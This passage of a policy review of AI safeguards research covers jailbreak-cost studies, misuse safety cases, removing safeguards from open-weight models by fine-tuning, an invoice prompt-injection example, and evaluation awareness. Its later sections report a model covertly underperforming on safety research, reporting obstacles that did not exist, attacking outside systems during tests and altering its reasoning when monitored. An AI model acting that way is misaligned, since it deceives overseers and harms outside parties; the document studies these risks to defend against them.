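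Newer figures do not show the steep rise continuing. In 2026 The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that UK AISI's experts needed six hours to bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final fix. Six hours may still be progress, because protection had been much weaker outside biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies reported that bypassing safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

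UK AISI found hardly any relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. Research programmes therefore cannot rely on models becoming more resistant to attack as they become more capable.

Expert hours are expensive to measure and vary with the expert. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates the price of finding an attack instead. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran 1,000 random combinations of known attack elements against each of four models (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields. They used the cost of the attempts and the share that worked to estimate what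 an attacker using their tools would spend to find a universal combination.

The estimated cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. No combination was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost for those two models above $14,000. This figure is a statistical lower limit, so it depends partly on how long the team kept trying. For example, a tester who sees no success in 1,000 independent tries can rule out only success rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

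The price also doesn't account for the attacker's skill. Of 500 combinations chosen by experts, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 63 and 18 of the 1,000 random ones. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, although these are often stronger. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test, to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's results are limited in the same way. Experts outside its paid exercise found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

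FAR.AI treats its test as a minimum standard, and the test suits that purpose better than ranking the strongest systems. A model that fails lacks defences that competitors already use, but a government can conclude from a pass only that the attacks requiring the least effort failed.

### The steps of a safeguard evaluation

A developer that has measured hours, prices and error rates for its safeguards still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model. Britain's AI Security Institute recommends five steps for making this decision.

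The developer first states what its safeguards must do, such as prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. This requirement is distinct from a rule that tells customers not to do so. It should name the attackers in question and any assumptions, since a safeguard that is adequate against a curious teenager may be useless against a state. The developer then lists the safeguards it plans to use, though it can withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers.

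The third step is to gather evidence through methods such as red-teaming and automated attacks, with outsiders either running the tests or reviewing them. Testers should test the system as customers will use it. During Anthropic's 2025 exercise, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this flaw.

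The developer then plans how it will reassess the safeguards after release, before judging whether everything is sufficient. The plan comes first because new bypasses will appear, and the developer has to show that the safeguards will keep meeting the requirement. The institute wants outsiders to review this justification and would like developers to publish it, redacted if necessary.

### A safety case for misuse

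The written justification can be a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the British defence ministry's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A developer can argue that a weak model lacks the ability to help an attacker, but once a model has dangerous abilities, the argument has to rely on safeguards.

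Clymer and colleagues, who include UK AISI staff, wrote such an argument for an imaginary developer worried about novices with less than $30,000. Its main claim is that the model does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. The supporting claims are easier to test. Examples are that the test questions represent what an attacker would ask, that the red team is more skilled than the novices, and that the developer will correct any problem within a month.

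The central measurement is a curve for each red team member that relates hours of work to the number of harmful requests answered. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the search, so the developer instead adds time to their scores for each ban they would have received. It uses a separate team to measure how long it takes to get a new account.

A model of the attackers then converts the delay into risk:

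annual risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful one, and p(t) the chance of success after an attacker has invested time t. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. Safeguards change p(t) by stretching the time. If r requests would take r/Q days without safeguards, at Q requests a day, and evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, then

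p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

In a hypothetical example, 20 people a year attempt to cause harm with a model's help, and each has a 5% chance of success once the model has answered 120 requests. At four requests a day this takes 30 days, and 12 of the 20 are willing to work that long, so the expected number of successes is 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 a year. If evading the safeguards adds half a day per request, the work takes 90 days, only two people persist, and the expected number falls to 0.1. If the same 20 people would achieve 0.05 successes a year without AI, the model adds 0.05 a year with safeguards and 0.55 without them.

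If somebody then posts a working bypass online, the added delay falls to almost nothing and the expected number of successes climbs back towards 0.6, though not immediately, because attackers still have to do the work. In a simulation with example values, Clymer and colleagues found that risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared. With those values, a developer that responds within one month is fast enough.

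The argument is weakest for harms that need little time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if an attacker could cause large-scale harm in a few days, and leave such cases as an open problem. This matters more now that misuse for cyberattacks is growing quickly. The estimates of how many people will try, and for how long, are little more than expert guesses. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one possible route, and other developers may need different thresholds or threat models. Even with uncertain numbers, a developer using this method must state which assumption its decision depends on, so a reviewer can ask what happens if that assumption is wrong by a factor of ten.

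### Questions that gain from international work

A company can tune its own classifier without foreign help, but it may not notice how the classifier performs in languages that few of its staff speak. Suppose 2% of requests are in one such language, and the system wrongly refuses 1% of those and 0.03% of all others. The overall false refusal rate is 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.03%, or about 0.05%, which looks excellent even though speakers of that language are wrongly refused over 30 times as often. The share of harmful requests that the system misses can also vary by language, and UK AISI warns that a monitoring model may be weaker than the main model in some languages. Researchers who speak the language can write realistic requests, including harmless ones that a translated test would leave out.

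Threat models, the descriptions of who might attack and how, also improve when countries pool what they know. Attempts at mass harm are rare, so no single police force sees enough to estimate how long people keep trying. Bengio and colleagues list better threat models and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents among the Singapore priorities. A joint group could agree on a range for each input to the risk calculation even if its governments then chose different thresholds, because how much risk to accept is a political decision that research cannot settle.

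This research most obviously lacks a common measure of attacker effort. Anthropic counts bypasses per thousand attempts, UK AISI counts expert hours, and FAR.AI estimates dollars. They also define success differently. Anthropic's graders require half the detail of an unprotected answer, while UK AISI looks for accuracy close to that of an unprotected model. A figure from one therefore cannot be converted into another, and a buyer cannot tell whether a safeguard that takes seven hours to bypass is stronger than one that costs $14,000 to bypass.

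MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, has designed a test that scores a system by the same criteria before and during an attack. UK AISI reports that the international network of institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining good practice in evaluation. A fixed public test will become less useful as developers train their models to pass it, so institutes would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

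An inexpensive first project would be to have several teams attack the same few systems, with each team recording its hours, spending and number of attempts. The results would show roughly how these three measures relate, and how much a score depends on which team did the testing. The teams could publish all of this without revealing how any bypass worked.

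## Researching safeguards for models anyone can download

Classifiers and account bans stop working once people run a model on their own computers. Users can also remove the safeguards built into the weights, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing the model's training on a smaller set of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

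OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update that flattered users, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Users were later downloading that model over 3 million times a month, and deleting it from a website that distributes models would not remove the copies already on other people's disks.

### How far open models trail closed ones

An open model is six months behind if it performs about as well as the best closed model of six months ago. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues put the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists newer figures in *Open-weight models*. In July 2026, UK AISI published its own tests of hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared benchmarks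 with public questions to those with secret ones.

| Source | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public questions | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, secret questions | 8 to 10 |

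The July and October 2026 estimates come from two groups that used different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened. By UK AISI's tests, the gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months measured for most of 2025. The shortest figures may understate the gap, since open models looked four months closer on public questions, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

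A model's price matters as well as its ability. One long simulated attack cost UK AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the testers.

### Keeping hazardous text out of the training data

If a model never learns how to make a weapon, it doesn't need a refusal that an attacker could remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well filtering the training text works as a safeguard. (The lead author is not the O'Brien who ran the expert survey on research priorities.) The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, and each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions.

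The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Over 90% of documents passed. A small classifier then checked the rest to separate hazardous texts from those that merely used words such as "pathogen". Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

For the main phase of training, the team removed every document the blocklist flagged (8.42%) without using the classifier. It compared a strict and a lenient filter only in the short final phase. The strict filter removed every flagged document (9.36%), while the lenient filter used the classifier and removed 4.96%.

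O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with harmless multiple-choice biology questions whose correct answers indicate hazardous knowledge. Some of these questions can be answered without that knowledge, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a second test in which the models assessed each choice without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

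The team then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology text. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Some of those safeguards failed even when the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

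The 10,000-step attack took little computing time in absolute terms. It ran for about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating the data and tests they used, but nobody knows how much a real attacker would need to spend.

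Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. The team generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. An agent with a search tool could find such a paper without the user's help. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, prevented the models from using the abstract to answer. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also put the answer in the prompt.

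It is uncertain how much this helps an attacker. Someone who already has the right paper can read it without a model. But human experts are better than novices at finding answers on the web, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models. If so, a model that lacks dangerous knowledge but has a search tool would still be less dangerous than a model that has the knowledge. They know of no direct test of this on large models.

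O'Brien and colleagues also suggest why filtering works better against knowledge than against behaviour. A model needs particular documents to learn a laboratory technique, but it can become rude or compliant without any particular text. Generating unsafe images may be more like behaviour than knowledge. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image generators that still produced unsafe pictures after training only on images that had passed a safety filter. Further training on only safe images made all of them less safe. A shared filter for abusive images would still be worth having, but it could not be the only safeguard against them.

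### Does slow relearning prove that the knowledge is gone?

Later experiments suggest that filtering could be made stronger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods worked better as the models grew, but frontier models are far larger than any in the experiment.

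In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medical text and periodically adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. For a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as after filtering alone.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) challenges the way researchers measure this resistance. It starts from the fact that two models can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by a weight w = 2. A developer could store the same model as 0.01 × v, with v = 200. In the simplest kind of training, each step would now change the multiplier by only 1/10,000 as much, so the model would look very resistant to retraining. But the developer has removed nothing from it, and an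 attacker who noticed could take larger steps.

The paper reports that the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model looks similarly resistant to tampering after a change of this general kind, which takes few resources. It concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once researchers allow for the way a model stores its weights. A filtered model would still lack the removed knowledge on the day of its release, which stops casual users from getting it. But if the model relearned that knowledge slowly in a test, this would not show how long a skilled attacker would need to restore it. Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, also rely partly on retraining tests, so a programme should have someone repeat those tests with rearranged weights before it recommends either method.

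### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Developers must filter data before training, and they may discover a mistake only at the end of an expensive run. Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer typically trains it further to make it worse on a "forget" set, such as texts on virus engineering, while keeping its performance on a "retain" set of everything else.

After unlearning, the knowledge usually returns quickly. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model that had undergone one well-known unlearning method. Since those examples didn't cover the missing subject, the model must still have contained most of the knowledge, and unlearning had mainly blocked the model from using it.

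Part of the problem is that some methods leave the weights at a point where a small change is enough to reverse the forgetting. Researchers have tried to correct this by training against the worst small change an attacker could make. One way to write the goal is

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ) + λR(θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights and δ for the attacker's change to them, which can be no larger than ρ. F measures how much of the forget set the model still knows, R measures the damage to its useful abilities, and λ sets the balance between the two. The inner maximum finds the change that brings back the most knowledge, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to withstand it. The weakness of this approach is that the developer has to choose a limit ρ, but somebody with their own copy of the model can keep training beyond it.

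Inventors often report that such defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of examples or steps of fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, the best lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them, and more durable methods tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to papers using different attacks, assumptions and measures, and provides a common set of tests. A funder could reduce the problem by paying a second team to attack each new defence, with a separate budget and no share in the credit for inventing it.

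### Testing the worst case before release

If attackers can remove the safeguards, the developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be without them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, using gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They made versions that no longer refused requests and were as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI kept these versions private.

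According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI ran the tests to find out whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also wanted to find out whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

Refusals fell to almost zero, so refusal training gave no protection against this attacker. The strengthened model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, at hacking and on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. It did about as well as o3 on biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the strengthened model did not reach High, and the company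 released gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues did not strengthen the rival open models in the same way, so their comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. They also found that OpenAI's filtering, which had roughly halved several sets of biology data, had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model may still learn a fact from half of the documents that contain it.

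Comparing a release with existing open models is reasonable, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But small increases can add up. If every developer is willing to release a model that scores up to 3 points higher than the best open model on a test of dangerous ability, five releases could raise the best score by 15 points, even though each developer truthfully reported a small change. OpenAI's first question avoids this problem because the High level stays the same when a competitor releases a model.

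The answer to that question may be different for newer models. Developers have since rated some closed models High for biological or cyber misuse, and open models catch up with closed ones within months. Attackers may also have better methods next year, and a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends testing many kinds of modification, including merging a model with others, and giving auditors full access to the weights. When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, gpt-oss was the only frontier open model they knew of whose developer had reported such tests.

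### A shared filter and the dispute over biology

A filter protects the public only if the other developers of capable open models use one too, because an attacker can choose a model trained without one. This is a better reason for international work than the savings, which are also real. Bengio and colleagues call shared filters an area of mutual interest, meaning that competitors lose little by sharing them. Each company can run the filter on its own computers without showing its training data to anyone.

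Somebody would have to maintain the filter, because terms change, new techniques appear, and hazardous texts exist in many languages. A blocklist and a classifier can also help somebody find the texts they are meant to remove. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the data they had filtered out. A joint programme could similarly publish a description of each category and restrict access to the examples. The safety institutes in the Network could plausibly keep those examples, since a company might hesitate to depend on a filter that a competitor controls. The institutes would need biologists and speakers of the main languages in the training data. Developers could report which version of the filter they used, so that auditors could later trace a gap in it.

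Agreement on what to filter should be easiest for sexual abuse images and weapons instructions, because no developer benefits from having these in its training data. Virology is harder, because vaccine researchers need some of the papers that a filter would remove. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not damage general ability, but they left virology and medical genetics out of their biology score. This was sensible, since those subjects overlap with the hazardous ones, but a vaccine researcher would notice a loss in those same subjects, so the finding does not settle whether filtering would hinder their work.

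The same dispute is sharper for biological models, because they learn from genetic sequences and have few uses outside biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. This makes the model less useful to researchers who study those viruses.

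Filtering hinders such researchers less because they can put the relevant papers in the prompt, although this workaround is also its main weakness. The provider of a hosted model could also give users it has checked access to a library of sensitive papers. A joint group might therefore agree on a narrow filter that everyone uses and let each developer decide whether to remove more. Token filtering could reduce the conflict further, since Rathi and Radford used it to remove medical knowledge with less loss of neighbouring biology knowledge than document filtering caused.

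### Whether to release the weights at all

Much safeguards research depends on open weights. A university team can retrain an open model, study its internal computations and publish the results without a company's permission. Casper and colleagues mention the release of DeepSeek R1, which let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to a provider, and nobody can withdraw it or change it without warning. By contrast, foreign users of Anthropic's newest models lost access under the US directive of June 2026. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that open models make the market less concentrated.

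The argument for restraint is based on current harm as well as future weapons. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers who wait can still release a model later, but they cannot undo a release made too early.

The benefits to research and competition apply to most open models, while the case for restraint is strongest for the few whose dangerous abilities exceed anything already available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes tiers of release based on a risk assessment. Developers can also give a small group access first and watch how people use the model, though this may not reveal what a criminal would do. Rules do not yet reflect either idea. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that the White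 House's voluntary reviews of frontier models did not appear to cover open ones. Tech Policy Press published an argument that developers should have the same duty to reduce risks whether or not they release the weights.

The two sides also disagree about how far resilience can make up for the missing safeguards. Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, thinks this is overstated. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. He believes developers should not openly release dangerous capabilities.

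UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but some defenders may need more time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the update. Faster updates would protect against such attacks from open and closed models alike, so resilience is worth funding whether or not open release is restricted. Resilience helps much less when someone turns a child's photograph into a sexual image, because detection tools can slow the image's spread only after the harm has begun.

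## Researching safeguards for AI agents and for models that detect tests

If a chatbot misreads an invoice, its user can still check the figure it gives, but an agent that makes the same mistake may pay the wrong company. IMDA, the Singaporean authority that helped to run the Consensus process, cites payments and changes to customer databases as examples of actions that make agents both useful and risky.

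Attackers can also redirect an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email, which is called prompt injection. When several agents work together, one agent can build on another's mistake. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who argue that agents that are safe on their own can form an unsafe system, even without an attacker.

### Ten principles for managing agents

In a companion report to the 2026 Consensus, Bengio and colleagues set out ten principles for managing these risks. They drew on developers' documentation, published research, and official guidance from China, the European Union, Singapore and the United States.

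| Stage | Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Least privilege | The agent can do only what its current task needs |
| Design | Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted, and for whom |
| Design | Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what the agent did |
| Testing | Validated deployment | Tests and release conditions match the agent's autonomy and the stakes |
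| Testing | Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attacks, including those that come through its tools |
| Testing | Multi-agent stability | Errors do not spread and grow from one agent to the next |
| Operation | Runtime assurance | The agent still behaves as it did in testing |
| Operation | Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions |
| Operation | Legibility | People can understand why it acted |
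| Operation | Human oversight | A person decides at points chosen for their risk |

Suppose a company has an agent that opens emailed invoices, matches each one to an order and schedules the payment. A fraudster sends a copy of a regular supplier's invoice containing hidden instructions for the agent to replace the supplier's bank details.

Least privilege can stop this fraud even if the agent is fooled. The agent needs to read the list of suppliers and pay the accounts on it, but it doesn't need to edit the list. If the company withholds permission to edit, the agent cannot carry out the hidden instruction. Telling the agent not to change bank details would be weaker protection, because the agent might not follow that instruction. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes a simulation in which UK AISI checked whether models stayed within the limits of a cybersecurity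 task. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Clearer instructions about the limits substantially reduced such attacks.

Traceable identity prevents confusion about who did what. The agent has its own credentials, which expire, and it acts on behalf of a named clerk without logging in as her. If a payment goes wrong, the company can tell whether the clerk or the agent scheduled it, and can cancel the agent's credentials without locking her out. The bank can also reject a program impersonating the agent. A log of what the agent read and did would lead investigators to the fraudulent invoice. The log contains bank details, so the company has to protect it.

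Before relying on the agent, the company should test it with invoices that contain hidden instructions and keep devising new attacks, because a defence that stops known attacks may fail against others. The company could first let the agent draft payments for a clerk to send, and later let it send small ones itself. If one agent reads the invoices, another matches them and a third pays, the company also has to test them together. Agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake. A cap on total payments per hour would limit the damage.

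Being able to interrupt a running agent keeps one error from turning into many. A clerk who notices the fraud can pause payments to that supplier while the agent continues with the rest. The agent must not be able to change the pause control. Stopping the agent does not recover money already sent, so the company might hold every payment for a day before releasing it. The company also has to monitor the agent's memory for changes, because if the agent has stored the false bank details as a fact, it could repeat the error next month.

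Human oversight covers cases where the agent has permission to do something harmful, such as paying a large invoice for goods that never arrived. But if a company receives 400 invoices a day and a clerk spends one minute on each, the review takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. People who have to approve that many requests start approving them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. If the clerk reviews only invoices with new bank details or amounts above €10,000, and these make up 3% of the total, the review takes 12 minutes. The clerk should see the original invoice as well as the agent's summary, since the summary may repeat the agent's mistake.

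### Which principles have mature tools

Bengio and colleagues found the most agreement on the design principles, in both official guidance and practice. Least privilege and identity management come from ordinary computer security, so developers can adapt existing tools. Several developers run agents in closed environments with limited access to files and networks, and Google and Alibaba already sell identity services for agents. But some systems create an agent for a single task and delete it soon afterwards, which makes lasting credentials impractical.

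The tools for later stages are less settled. Developers agree that people must be able to stop an agent, but are still working out how to undo a group of its actions together. The EU's AI Act and American and Chinese guidance call for explanations of AI decisions, but most explanation methods were designed for single outputs and work poorly on long chains of actions. Human approval is already common but is proving hard to sustain. Anthropic's data are somewhat reassuring, because experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often.

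The least mature areas are the safety of the outside tools that agents use and interactions between agents. Changing a tool, or even just its description, can change how an agent behaves. Companies are reluctant to let outsiders test how their proprietary agents interact with a competitor's. A government institute could plausibly host such tests, because neither company would have to give its model to the other. For least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, a programme may achieve more by paying for common formats and adoption than by looking for new methods.

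The ten principles cover agents that malfunction, are attacked or are misused. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goal. Permissions and approvals would still limit what such an agent could do, but identifying its goal requires testing its behaviour, and these tests have become harder to trust.

### Why a pass means less when a model recognises the test

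Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass and then misbehave in use. It might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, so that developers apply weaker safeguards than they should.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of ordinary situations, recognises a share r of the tests, and always behaves well in those. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

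m = (1 − r) × p

If a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest, testers see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of tests, a tenth of the true rate. A clean result is also weaker evidence. If the model passed 1,000 tests but recognised 900 of them, only the other 100 provide evidence, so testers can rule out only failure rates above about 3%, instead of 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Testers cannot easily correct for this because they rarely know what share of tests the model recognised.

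Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and developers count these remarks. OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to safety documentation quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz adds that the earlier model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it. A count of remarks is therefore a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, and it could fall simply because the model writes less.

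Models' ability to detect tests already affects how developers interpret their own results. Anthropic's larger models score better on its automated tests for misalignment, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, cautioned that the models' growing awareness of evaluations complicates this comparison, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The larger models may be better aligned, better at recognising tests, or both.

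### More realistic tests

Researchers can try to make tests harder to detect by making them look more like ordinary work. OpenAI compared models in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many serious warnings of misalignment in the simulation as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks from real work probably contain fewer clues that a model is being tested than invented scenarios do, but they also contain fewer incentives to misbehave, so they may reveal little about rare and serious misconduct.

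Researchers can also have AI models build the tests. Anthropic's Petri uses one agent to create a realistic setting with tools and hold a long exchange with the model under test. Other models score the transcripts, and people read the worst ones. Anthropic and OpenAI used Petri in a joint evaluation, and UK AISI has used it in its own testing, making it one of the few agent tests that competing companies and a government already share.

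However, an agent with real internet access can do real damage, as agents from both companies did when they broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. Testers therefore need realistic copies of websites, company networks and email accounts, which are expensive to build and maintain. Several institutes could share the cost, but they would have to keep the copies private, as with test questions.

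### Keeping written reasoning readable

Many models write out intermediate reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text helped Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, when he led an outside inquiry into the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He wrote that not having reasoning transcripts would have greatly hindered the inquiry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo "piensa" la IA* (2026).

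OpenAI has tested how far models can control their written reasoning. Researchers gave models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to change how they wrote their reasoning. If a model can easily follow such instructions, a reader has less reason to trust that the text reflects how it solved the problem, so a low score is better. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. In a separate evaluation, Astra wrote shorter reasoning when researchers merely told it that they were monitoring the text.

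The increase is large, but it measures ability rather than intent. OpenAI cautioned that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at avoiding detection in other tests, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. The figures suggest that monitors may soon miss more.

OpenAI staff had noticed that, during safety research, GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. According to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% otherwise. In most of the work sessions where staff had noticed the problem, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision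 to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the problem.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence of a strategy behind this. The model may have found the tasks suspicious without refusing them. The explanation makes little practical difference to a safeguards programme whose researchers use AI agents, because the work suffers either way. The researchers could give an agent some of their tasks again with a neutral description and compare the results.

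Developers can influence how readable the reasoning is. Инк reports that OpenAI's researchers linked the decline to the models' growing ability, their design, training methods and efforts to save computing power. They had also found that a smaller model with long written reasoning sometimes matches a stronger model that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, so readability, like filters, adds overhead. A shared programme could measure that overhead for several companies' models and show how much safety a company gives up when it chooses the model that uses less computing power.

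Some companies say they already consider how their development decisions affect monitoring. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was pausing some model development, partly to make sure it could monitor the models, as Bensinger (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. Before Anthropic adopts major changes to its training methods, it assesses how they affect monitoring, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Neither article describes a threshold that would make the company reject a more capable design.

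### Examining a model's internals

If a model writes down less of its reasoning, researchers can look for the rest in the model's internal computations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding models to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

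The linear probe is a simple method that could, in principle, detect that a model has recognised a test even if the model writes nothing about it. To build a probe for a concept, such as cats, researchers average the model's internal activity over many texts about that concept. Anthropic also uses linear probes to detect misuse.

More ambitious methods have a mixed record. Around 2023, researchers began to map millions of concepts to combinations of artificial neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how different teams produced different maps of the same model, and how a pattern that seemed to represent God also appeared in unrelated text. The maps generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection.

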